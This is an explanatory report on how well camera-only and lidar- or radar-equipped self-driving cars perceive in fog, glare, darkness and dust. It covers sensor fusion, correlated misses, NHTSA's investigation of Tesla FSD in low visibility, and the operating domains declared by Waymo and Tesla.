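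Fog can reduce a lidar's range more than a camera's, because a laser pulse has to cross the fog twice. With visibility of 100 metres, the echo from an object 50 metres away has only 2% of its clear-air strength. If a lidar can just detect a surface at 200 metres on a clear day, the echo from that surface at 50 metres is normally 16 times as strong as it needs to be, but the fog cuts it to about a third of the necessary strength. The lidar's range for that surface drops to about 40 metres, while a camera could still make out a large dark object by daylight at about 80 metres. Droplets close to the lidar also return echoes, which appear as dots in empty air. At night the camera loses much of its advantage, because light from the headlights must also cross the fog twice.

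Radar is the sensor least affected by these conditions. Car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog with little loss. Raindrops are closer to that length, and heavy rain weakens the signal somewhat. Miller describes how, in the 2005 desert race, the radar on Stanford's car could still detect metal obstacles when dust from the vehicle ahead obscured the camera and the lidar. But radar's low resolution makes it poor at detecting a pedestrian beside a parked car.

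### The argument from human eyes

People drive in all these conditions without lasers, which was Karpathy's main point in 2019. He argued that light carries enough information for driving, and that cameras with an artificial neural network can use it as well as eyes and a brain do.

The first step is sound, but the second depends on how well the parts match. Car cameras are better than eyes in some respects and worse in others. The camera's detail figure is based on the lens used in the earlier distance examples.

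| | Human eye | Car camera |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest to darkest in one view | Several thousand to 1 | About 1,000,000 to 1, by merging exposures |
| Fine detail | 60 points per degree, in the central 2 degrees only | 35 pixels per degree, across the picture |
| Opening that gathers light at night | 5 to 7 mm | About 3 mm |
| Time to adjust to darkness | Up to half an hour | A few frames |
| Movement | Eyes and head turn freely | Fixed to the car |

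Eyes and cameras are probably not far apart in their sensitivity to light at night. Miller argues that eyes have an advantage because the retina has separate cells for low light, the rods. But rods need many minutes to reach full sensitivity, and headlights keep a driver's rods from reaching it. The pupil is wider than a small camera lens and gathers several times as much light, but a silicon pixel registers a larger share of the light that reaches it.

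Human drivers' clearest advantage over cameras in glare is that they can move. A driver with the sun in their eyes can lower the visor, squint, wipe the windscreen, or shift a few centimetres so that the roof edge blocks the sun. A fixed camera can do none of this, and a second camera beside it faces the sun at the same angle. However, eight cameras cover every direction at once and are not distracted by phones.

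Even if Karpathy is entirely right, he has shown only that a camera-only car could drive as well as a person, which is a bigger weakness in his argument than any gap between eyes and cameras. Rival robotaxis aim to do considerably better, and human eyesight is a poor standard after dark, when about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths on American roads occur. A defender can fairly answer that people also crash because they are drunk, tired or slow to react, so a computer with ordinary eyesight could still drive more safely than they do.

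### A pedestrian in dark clothes

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) on an unlit road, and a person in a dark coat is standing in its lane. The car's stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop.

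If the cameras detect the person only 35 metres away, the car travels 10 metres while reacting and has 25 metres left to brake. It hits the person at about 44 kilometres an hour, which is a serious crash. A human driver who noticed the person at the same point but took 1.5 seconds to react would hit them much faster, at 67 kilometres an hour.

Lidar changes the result because it detects the person sooner. Even if a lidar's range falls from 300 metres for a white van to about 105 metres for a dark coat, that is still twice the distance the car needs.

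The camera car can either brake harder or drive more slowly. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, which a dry road allows, would stop it in 35 metres. With the gentler braking, it could stop within 35 metres if it drove at 59 kilometres an hour, but the journey would take longer. Driving more slowly only works if the car can determine how far ahead it can detect such a person.

### Tesla's reply

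*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) recounts Musk's claim that conflicting sensors are riskier than a single kind of sensor. Tesla also responds in two other ways.

One answer is to give the network raw sensor data, which Tesla calls direct photon counting. Cameras normally process their readings into a picture for human viewers, and this discards detail. If a camera squeezed a brightness range of a million to one into 256 equal steps, each step would be about 5.5% brighter than the last. The veiled trailer differs from the sky by 2%, so both could easily land on the same step, while the raw counts would preserve the difference. Real cameras do better than this example because their processing adjusts to each part of the picture.

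That is an improvement, but it recovers only what the sensor recorded. Raw data cannot restore detail in a pixel that has filled up, remove the random variation in a faint signal or bring back light that fog scattered away. Tesla made a much stronger claim on an earnings call in April 2025, saying that photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the agency still did not know in March 2026 when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

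Tesla's other approach is to slow the car down. In May 2025, Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* described a car in a downpour that capped its speed and displayed a message about poor road conditions. Version 15 of FSD reached its first customers on 21 November 2026. It controls speed more smoothly in rain and other bad weather, according to *FSD v15推送 危险场景应对能力提升25倍* by the Chinese blogger smoothY蓝波 (2026). 试驾备忘录 reports that Musk publicly endorsed an owner's account of using version 15 in fog.

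Version 15 also has a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets the camera images, which Tesla's robotaxis also use. Tesla claims that the encoder makes critical interventions by the driver 25 times rarer (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). The company has published neither the underlying rate nor the data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain, if any, comes in poor visibility.

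### The Florida crashes and the federal investigation

The two fatal Florida crashes, in 2016 and 2019, resembled the white-trailer example. According to the news site Teslarati, Tesla said that the bright sky had hidden the trailer from the cameras in the first crash. The sky is only part of the explanation, because Autopilot at that time was not designed to recognise traffic crossing its path. NHTSA still wrote to Tesla in the summer of 2016 to ask how the system determined that its camera input was "compromised or degraded", and how it told the driver.

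Ten years later NHTSA is investigating almost the same question. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after finding four reports of crashes in which a Tesla on FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, the car killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage at which it decides whether to press for a recall. The opening document covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death (NHTSA, 2026).

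The alleged defect is in the software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software in mid-2021, when it began removing radar. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

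Nine crashes are very few for a system that customers have used for billions of miles, so the investigation is evidence of a type of failure but gives little evidence of how often it happens. The true number may be higher. The agency thinks gaps in Tesla's records could have led to under-reporting, and FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, mentions six more crashes under review. Supervising drivers must also have prevented some crashes that nobody recorded.

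EA26002 covers only supervised FSD, in which a late warning leaves the driver no time to act. A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, and if its software doesn't detect that the cameras' view is degraded, it won't slow down. The fault would therefore directly undermine Tesla's second answer.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal file called "Radar Saves Us", including emails, test records and supporting reports. Tesla had already handed over the file, which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a vision-only system. The title is suggestive, but the file is not public, so it is unclear whether it describes a proposal, a test result or something else.

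The same letter asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks Tesla whether 15 of its public statements are accurate. One is Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Perhaps the most useful request is for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Outsiders could then replace the assumed 35 metres in the pedestrian example with a measured figure.

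Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". The answers may never be made public. In 2025 Tesla requested confidentiality for all of an earlier reply, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists. The August memo appears to be the agency's latest public document on the case. 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as current on 5 December, but this is weak evidence because the publisher labels the article as AI-generated.

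### Disturbing the sensors of a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tests both kinds of sensor under controlled conditions. Two driving systems took turns driving a Volkswagen Passat, fitted with cameras and lidars, at 20 kilometres an hour along a 450-metre public street with bends, parked cars and no lane markings. One was a small neural network that steered directly from camera images and had been trained on 150 drives along the same street. The other grouped lidar points to find obstacles, then planned a path around them using a detailed map.

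The researchers collected 72 artificial disturbances that imitate weather and sensor faults. As the car drove, they altered its live sensor data using the disturbances that ran fast enough, starting with the most severe version and moving to a milder one after each failure.

| Simulated condition | Camera system, five levels | Lidar system, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sun | Failed at the top three | Failed at the top two |
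| Fog | Too slow to simulate live | Failed at all three |
| Rain | Too slow to simulate live | Failed at all three |
| Snow | Passed one version at full strength, failed another at all but the mildest level | Failed at the top two |
| Darkened picture | Failed only at the highest | Not tested |

The table shows how easily poor conditions can make a system that relies on lidar fail. On recorded data, the lidar software still found 91% of its usual obstacles in the simulated rain, yet the car failed at every severity level. The researchers noticed that vehicles sometimes vanished for a few frames, and they suspect that this was enough to confuse the planner. The table cannot show which sensor copes better, because the severity levels for the two sensors have no common scale and the systems differ in much more than their sensors.

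They also drove the camera system in real conditions, where it completed one of 12 runs. It failed all three runs in sun glare, twice within the first 15% of the route, and every run with mud or raindrops on the windscreen. It finished one of three on a wet road. A second version with the same design, whose training set included an equal number of artificially disturbed pictures, completed all 12 runs.

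This is good evidence for Tesla's side. The glare left enough information in the picture to steer by, but the first network had not learned to use it. Training on rather crude pictures fixed that. But the task was to follow a short, familiar street at low speed, which is far easier than finding a dark-clad pedestrian at 70 kilometres an hour. The simulations also did not reliably predict performance in real weather. The original network passed the test with artificial raindrops at full strength, on a slightly shorter route, but failed all three tests with real raindrops.

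### What changes in a new place

A new location can change how often the car meets glare, darkness, fog and dust, but not how they affect its sensors. In late December the sun stays within 10 degrees of the horizon for about 54 minutes after sunrise in Austin and about 75 minutes in Minneapolis, and for the same time before sunset. Glare is worst on streets that run towards the sunrise or sunset. Desert cities have dust storms, and northern cities have snow, which hides lane markings and sticks to lenses. Tesla's driverless taxis have so far operated only in Texas and Florida, where snow is rare.

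Unlit roads are the clearest case for lidar, because darkness shortens a camera's range but not lidar's. A robotaxi company that moved from Phoenix to a foggy coast would lose much of its lidar's range in fog, and in daylight it might depend more on its cameras and radar. The argument's third premise, that lidar measures distance whether or not the scene is familiar, therefore holds in darkness and mostly in glare, but not in thick fog. Any operator can suspend service in bad weather, whatever sensors it uses.

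Local conditions also matter for the software that detects poor visibility. NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data for this software, so the detector is a learned model. A detector trained on Texan glare and Florida rain might not recognise blowing snow, and the car would then fail to slow down. Tesla's customers already drive in snow and dust, so the company probably has examples to train on.

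Tesla's published safety figures cannot show how well that training has worked. *Article 39*, which explains the company's FSD safety dashboard, states that the fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, time of day or lighting. If drivers tend to switch FSD off when visibility worsens, the figures will mostly reflect its performance in good conditions.

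## What a second kind of sensor adds

Darkness shortens a camera's range but not lidar's, while fog shortens both. The value of a second sensor therefore depends on whether it fails in the same conditions as the first. Engineers call a system redundant if it has more than one way of doing a job, and diverse if those ways work on different principles. Two identical cameras side by side are redundant, so one still works if the other's lens cracks. But they are not diverse, so a low sun dazzles both at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes two safeguards fail together.

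### How often both sensors miss

Suppose a car's cameras miss an object once in 1,000 encounters and its lidar misses one once in 100. If the misses are independent, meaning a camera miss doesn't change the chance of a lidar miss, lidar misses 1 in 100 of the objects that the cameras miss. Both then miss an object once in 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 encounters, so adding lidar makes complete misses 100 times rarer, even though lidar alone misses objects ten times as often as the cameras do.

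But many of the objects that cameras miss are small, far away or half hidden behind a parked van, which makes them hard for lidar to detect too. If lidar misses a tenth of the objects that cameras miss, both sensors fail together once in 10,000 encounters, ten times as often as if their misses were independent. A correlation of only about 0.03 between the two sensors' misses is enough to produce that difference.

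Cao and colleagues counted how often their camera and lidar detectors missed the same object. Of about 188,000 labelled objects from nuScenes, the camera detector missed 53.6% and the lidar detector 39.8%. If the misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 21% of the time, but they did so 31% of the time. The lidar detector missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector had missed, and only 19% of those the camera detector had found. Within 10 metres of the car, the shares were 28% and 13%. The table applies these overlaps to the hypothetical camera that misses once in 1,000 encounters.

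| Share of the camera's misses that lidar also misses | Both miss once in |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100,000 encounters |
| 10% | 10,000 |
| 28% (nuScenes, within 10 metres) | 3,600 |
| 58% (nuScenes, all distances) | 1,700 |

The bottom two rows are probably too pessimistic. The count treats each moment separately, but a moving car takes dozens of readings of the same pedestrian as it approaches. The count also includes badly placed boxes as misses. And a very good camera system's rare misses may have different causes from a research model's. If glare causes most of those rare misses, lidar will catch nearly all of them.

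The same arithmetic applies to a new city. Suppose unfamiliar scenes double the cameras' misses from 1 to 2 per 1,000 encounters. If lidar still catches nine-tenths of the objects the cameras miss, the multi-sensor car's misses rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per 1,000, an increase one-tenth as large as the camera-only car's. If the software that interprets lidar data also does worse in the new scenes and misses a fifth of those objects instead of a tenth, the multi-sensor car's increase is 0.3. Lidar would have to miss more than 55% of them before the multi-sensor car's misses rose by more than the camera-only car's. This assumes that the two cars have equally good cameras and software, which nobody outside the companies can check.

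### Why the overlap is hard to measure

If both sensors miss an object, the car has no record that it was there. Finding such cases requires another source of information, usually people who label the recordings afterwards. Since the nuScenes boxes come from lidar data, an object that returned no lidar echoes may have no label, and the count of objects missed by both sensors would then be too low.

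A bigger obstacle is that joint misses are rare. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how much testing a second sensor can save. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that both sensors miss together less than once in 10 million encounters. Testing the whole system takes about 30 million encounters without a joint miss. If the sensors are independent, each one only has to miss less than once in about 3,200 encounters, because 3,200 squared is roughly 10 million. Showing that takes about 12,000 encounters per sensor. But the company also has to show that the sensors are independent, or that the correlation between their misses is below about 0.0003, and this takes some 27 million encounters, which cancels nearly all the saving.

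According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation*, a 2025 paper on residual risk, redundancy can reduce the testing needed only if engineers verify that the channels are independent or account for any dependence in their statistics.

Shared software makes overlapping errors more likely. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and the correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71. Giving the networks different designs barely changed it. Training them on separate data lowered it to 0.58, still far above 0.0003. To imitate different sensors, they showed each network the same three-dimensional digit from a different direction, which lowered the correlation further but not far enough. These are toy tasks, and the researchers caution that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

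In a car, the camera and lidar data often go into one network. That network counts as a single system in testing, so its maker can't multiply the two sensors' miss rates as if they failed independently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also describes when sensor faults are independent. They are fairly independent when the sun blinds a camera and radar keeps working. They may not be when software delays or freezes the data before fusion, or when a sensor shifts on its mounting and still appears healthy. The paper's test software can delay camera images by up to 0.8 seconds. In a car moving at 20 metres a second, that delay would make a parked car appear 16 metres from its true position.

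### Backup and fusion

A backup sensor matters only once the main one has failed. Fusion uses every sensor all the time, and the simplest version is a weighted average. Suppose a camera puts a car 52 metres ahead with a typical error of 2 metres, while radar puts it at 50 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the square of its error, which gives 0.25 for the camera and 1 for the radar. Weighting by precision, the combined distance is

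(0.25 × 52 + 1 × 50) / 1.25 = 50.4 metres,

and its typical error is 1/√1.25, or about 0.9 metres. The result is better than either sensor alone, so even the worse one has helped.

If a lidar with an error of 0.15 metres replaced the radar, the camera would get less than 1% of the weight and reduce the error by less than a millimetre. Cameras therefore add almost nothing to the distance estimate once the car has a good lidar return, so most of the gain from combining cameras with lidar must come from identifying objects.

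### When the sensors disagree

Elon Musk has long argued that a second kind of sensor makes a car less safe. *Tesla all in for computer vision* recounts that in April 2021 he asked which to believe when radar and vision disagree, and answered that vision is much more precise. Electrek (2025) quotes a later post in which he blamed "sensor contention" and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He also wrongly claimed that this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, and Waymo later opened freeway rides to the public.

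The weighted average handles small disagreements well. The camera and radar in the example differ by 2 metres, and with errors of 2 metres and 1 metre, a typical difference is √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 metres. But if the camera measured 90 metres and the radar 50, the difference would be 18 times the typical one, so at least one sensor would be badly wrong. The average would be 58 metres, where there is probably nothing. Musk has a point here, because software that blindly averaged the two would do harm.

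Modern fusion networks learn how much weight to give each sensor, and how well they do so depends on their training data. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested BEVFusion, a well-known network that merges camera and lidar data in a shared overhead map. On nuScenes it scored 66.9 mAP with both sensors, 56.4 without cameras and only 1.1 without lidar. They then trained a modified version on a mix of data from both sensors, from cameras alone and from lidar alone. It scored 67.4 with both sensors, 64.5 without cameras and 20.0 without lidar.

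Narayanan and colleagues also hid sensors at random during training. Their model kept 85% of its mAP with no cameras and 67% with no lidar. Its full score was 74.9, so it would score about 50 without lidar, well below the 59 to 61 of the best camera-only models. A multi-sensor car that loses its lidar may therefore perceive worse than a car designed to use only cameras. It could perhaps still stop safely, but it should not continue in service.

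A damaged sensor can harm perception more than a missing one. With dense simulated fog in the camera images, the modified network of Essl and colleagues fell from 69.7 to 35.7 on the nuScenes detection score. With the cameras removed, it scored 69.6. If the simulated fog also thinned the lidar data, part of the drop in fog comes from that. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same failure in networks that label every point in a scene. To reduce it, the paper's network estimates how reliable the images are and gives poor ones less weight. Under sensor failures it lost 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for a strong existing model.

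Other researchers vary how much the system relies on each sensor within a single scene. *SARFusion* (2026) uses an estimate of overall conditions and evidence about each object to choose the camera, the lidar or both for that object. Cao and colleagues mapped how reliable each sensor tends to be at each position around the car. Adding this map raised the scores of two simpler fusion networks by 1.1 and 1.3 mAP. A network that already adapted its weights gained only 0.1, which suggests that better networks learn most of this information without the map.

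The strongest reply to Musk is that removing a sensor can end a disagreement without correcting the error behind it. If the cameras put a stopped lorry at 90 metres when it is at 50, removing the radar also removes the evidence that the distance is wrong. Possenti and colleagues recommend using such inconsistencies to detect a sensor that has shifted on its mounting. Tesla's cars can compare cameras whose views overlap, though a condition such as fog will often spoil both pictures.

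### False alarms and new faults

Extra sensors also bring extra errors, and their effect depends on how the car combines the sensors' reports. Suppose the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle. If the cameras report a false obstacle every 1,000 miles and radar every 500, the car brakes for nothing three times in 1,000 miles. Braking only when both report an obstacle would remove nearly all of this false braking, but the car would then miss whatever either sensor missed. With the miss rates from the start of this section, that is about 11 objects in every 1,000, compared with 1 for cameras alone.

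*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that braking doesn't cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. Many don't, so false braking at high speed is a hazard.

Radar is the most likely source of false targets. Its waves can bounce off a building or a barrier before they return, which makes an object appear where there is none. Other cars' radars can also create false targets, and lidars can interfere with one another in a similar way. Possenti and colleagues also describe how heat might bend a radar's casing slightly and shift its beam, so that false targets come and go with the temperature. They inferred this from known faults and give no figure for how often it happens on the road. A camera-only car has none of these faults, though it still has to keep its eight cameras aligned with one another.

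Tesla is the only large company that has tried removing a sensor from cars already on the road. Musk says it turned off radar to increase safety. However, InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post investigation in which former employees, test drivers and safety officials described more crashes and near misses after the change. Their accounts don't provide crash rates, and Tesla was changing its software at the same time.

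### A sensor problem or an AI problem

Tesla's main argument for using only cameras is no longer sensor contention, or disagreement between sensors. Asked about cameras during his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, said, "It's actually not a sensor problem. It's an AI problem." He thinks cameras already capture enough information and the difficulty is extracting it. Engineers in the DARPA races needed lidar because their software was not good enough to do without it.

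Elluswamy's best example is a car ahead that turned too sharply during a lane change. Tesla's software began braking before that car hit the barrier. Lidar could have measured the car's position, but a network would still have had to predict what would happen next. Elluswamy also says that thirty seconds of footage from eight cameras comes to roughly two billion tokens, the small units into which such networks divide their input. The network has to produce two numbers from them, one for steering and one for acceleration, and the hard part is learning which details should affect those numbers.

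He is right about many mistakes. Most of the interventions in Horizon's road tests concerned traffic lights and routes, and in the Volkswagen experiment better training let a camera system steer through glare. But cameras don't get "enough information" when mud covers the lens or dust fills the air.

In August 2026 Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave the opposing case in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School. According to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, he said that the different kinds of sensor are "not backups to each other". Each has its own encoder, and Waymo fuses the results into one view. (A year earlier, as Mathews reports, his colleague Srikanth Thirumalai had called lidar and radar "an additional safety net". Both can be true, since a sensor that contributes all the time can also cover for one that fails.)

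Dolgov accepted that people drive with eyes alone. He said cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for a system meant only to "approximately match human performance". But he argued that for a car that has to be much safer than a person, weak sensing makes the safety curve flatten "way too early". He also conceded that more sensors mean more complexity, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), which quotes his remarks at length.

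He said that each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the one before. A camera-only system might improve quickly at first, perform well in a demonstration and then stall. In one of his examples, lidar detected a pedestrian whom the cameras could barely see in a Phoenix dust storm. In another, a branch got stuck on a Waymo and the wipers couldn't clear it, but the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

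Dolgov chose the examples, and his company, Waymo, competes with Tesla and has invested heavily in lidar. Neither report of the talk includes a measurement of where the camera curve flattens. Waymo could produce one for its own system by replaying recorded drives with lidar and radar removed, but the limits of its cameras and software may differ from those of Tesla's.

Dolgov and Elluswamy disagree less than it seems about human-level driving. Dolgov grants that cameras can roughly achieve it. Elluswamy's argument from eyesight, like Karpathy's, supports only human-level driving, though Elluswamy also talks of a car that "doesn't need to crash ever".

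### Keeping the sensors apart

Waymo has another objection to relying on one large network. It told Axios that it had tried systems that go straight from sensor data to steering and found that they offered too few safety guarantees (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). One possible guarantee is a simple check that runs separately from the learned driver.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a check into a small rover with a camera and a lidar. A neural network drives the rover. A monitor and a simpler controller, neither of which uses a learned model, run in an isolated part of the same computer and use only lidar data. The software reduces each lidar sweep to three distances, straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. As an obstacle gets nearer, the controller caps the speed at 1.5 metres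 a second, then at 1, and then stops the rover until a human operator confirms that it can continue.

The researchers drove the rover along a 20-metre corridor and threw a cardboard box in front of it. The monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between lidar sweeps. The test shows that the monitor can override the network quickly, but it shows much less about sensor diversity. The network used the same three lidar distances as the monitor, and the camera only read a QR code at the end of the corridor, so a lidar fault would have corrupted the input to both.

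The rule would also need to change for street driving. The rover can stop for anything too close, but a car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs about 25 metres to stop and often follows the car ahead more closely than that, so the same rule would make it brake constantly. A road version needs the speeds of other vehicles and some prediction of what they will do. The team had a mild version of this problem in the corridor, where it kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops.

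I-Connect007's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite* describes the True Redundancy design of Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving systems to carmakers. In this design, a camera-only subsystem and a lidar-radar subsystem work independently. Mobileye had earlier released videos of a car driving with the camera subsystem alone. The separation lets engineers test each subsystem by itself, which a single fused network does not allow. It doesn't prove that the subsystems fail independently, and the car still needs a rule for what to do when they disagree.

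Each subsystem has to cover the surroundings by itself, so the design needs many sensors. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD, a van that uses Mobileye's system, has 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*. The plan was for the vans to go driverless in the United States in the second half of 2026. InsideEVs describes them as driverless and in testing in Los Angeles, but it is unclear whether a specialist still rides in each one. In May 2026 Mobileye announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing body, had certified its safety approach for Level 4, which is a judgement on the method and not a crash record. Mobileye also plans its own robotaxi service, starting with about 100 vehicles in one large American city in 2027.

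## The conditions a driverless car is designed for

No set of sensors works on every road in every kind of weather, so an operator has to decide in which conditions its cars may drive themselves. The SAE standard J3016 calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). They can include the type of road, the area, the time of day, the weather and the traffic.

The operational design domain (ODD) covers weather and road conditions as well as the geofence, so a street inside the geofence can be outside the ODD on an icy morning. The ODD is the company's claim about what the system can do, and it may not match the conditions in which the car is actually safe.

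In May 2026 Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas. SFist (2026) reports that a recall over the same problem had come only two weeks earlier. The domain that Waymo declares in California covers all rain but does not mention standing water.

### Two domains on paper

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for police and fire crews dated 27 April, describes the domain of its taxis.

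| Part of the domain | Waymo, California | Tesla, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks, driveways | The same kinds, plus parking garages, charging stations and car washes |
| Speed | All speed limits | No limit given |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless trips with widespread snow or ice on the road | Light and moderate rain, fog and snow, but not heavy rain, floods, snowy or icy roads, or hurricane-strength winds |
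| Light | Day and night | Day and night |
| Area | Marked parts of Northern and Southern California | No boundary given |

Tesla's declared domain therefore lets its taxis drive on any public road in ordinary weather, but the actual service is much smaller. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reports that the Houston service covered about 24 square miles of suburbs north-west of the city when it opened that April. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that Tesla cut its service hours to end at 10 pm, although the declared domain includes the whole night.

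Waymo's domain also covers more conditions than its service does. According to the letter, the company may at any time restrict some or all of its cars, for example during certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. These working limits matter most for safety, and neither company publishes them in full.

Neither document mentions sun glare or airborne dust, two of the conditions in NHTSA's investigation of supervised FSD. The *First Responder Interaction Plan* of another operator in Texas is more specific. It excludes freeways, unpaved roads and slopes steeper than 8%, allows only normal weather, and restricts driving at sunrise and sunset if glare affects the sensors. After a crash, an investigator could check most of those limits against a map and a weather report, but it would be much harder to show that rain had stopped being "moderate".

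States also differ in how closely they supervise companies. California's DMV has to approve changes to Waymo's domain. Texas has required a state authorisation since May 2026, and Tesla has one, but companies attest to their own compliance, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026).

A driverless car's domain can grow with experience. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) describes the state's first permit for test cars with nobody at the wheel. The permit covered highways with limits of up to 65 miles an hour, and Waymo's cars could handle fog and light rain at the time. Eight years later, the company's domain has no upper speed limit and includes all rain.

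### Detecting the edge of the domain

A car can easily enforce some limits by comparing its position with the geofence and the time with its service hours. Judging whether fog has become too thick is much harder, because the car has to use the sensors that the fog is degrading. Tesla's software allegedly had this kind of problem, failing to detect that poor visibility was impairing its cameras.

Once a Level 4 car detects that it can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. J3016 describes this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. California's regulations call it a "low-risk operating condition", without saying that the car must stop. Waymo's cars use live sensor data and a detailed map to choose a stopping place. Tesla's cars are designed to pull over at the nearest safe place if they encounter extreme weather or have a hardware or connection fault. After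 a collision, they stop in their lane with the hazard lights on, according to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*.

A stop can be dangerous too, especially on a fast road, so a car can't stop whenever it is in doubt. Suppose a car leaves its domain without warning once in 1,000 hours, and its software catches 99% of these exits but raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. In 1,000 hours, the car would make about 11 emergency stops, 10 of them needless. It would miss one exit in every 100,000 hours, or every 2.5 million miles at 25 miles an hour. More sensitive software would miss fewer exits but cause more needless stops.

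### A dust cloud at 45 miles an hour

Suppose a car is travelling at 45 miles an hour (20 metres a second) on a desert road by day, and a dust cloud covers the road 150 metres ahead. Visibility inside the cloud is 30 metres, and a dark lorry has stopped 40 metres inside it. With the half-second reaction time and braking of 5 metres per second squared used earlier, the car needs 50 metres to stop.

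| Sensor | Distance at which it detects the lorry | Impact speed after entering at 45 mph | Highest speed that leaves room to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30 m | 32 mph | 34 mph |
| Lidar | 18 m | 40 mph | 25 mph |
| Radar | More than 100 m | No impact | More than 45 mph |

The lidar figure is for a unit that can only just detect the lorry at 200 metres in clear air. It also assumes that dust scatters laser light about as much as visible light.

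A camera-only car that drives into the cloud at 45 miles an hour will therefore hit the lorry, however well its software recognises lorries. Its safety depends on what it does before it reaches the cloud. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop it in 67 metres, so the software has about four seconds to decide. A dust cloud is easy to detect by day, but its density is hard to judge from outside. If visibility inside were 10 metres instead of 30, the highest safe speed would be about 17 miles an hour. The main clue in the picture is how far into the cloud the lane markings remain visible, and a network would have to learn to use it. In its plan for first responders, Tesla says its cars pull over in extreme weather, but its examples do not include dust. InsideEVs reported that NHTSA had asked about dust, glare and fog when it questioned Tesla about its robotaxi plans.

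In the multi-sensor car, lidar detects this lorry later than the camera does, but it does better with objects that blend into the dust. A pedestrian only 10% darker than the dust would become visible to the camera at about 12 metres, which fits Dolgov's example from the Phoenix dust storm. Lidar also picks up echoes from the dust itself. The echoes give the distance to the edge of the cloud, and how quickly they fade shows how dense it is. The car can therefore measure dust conditions that the camera-only car must estimate.

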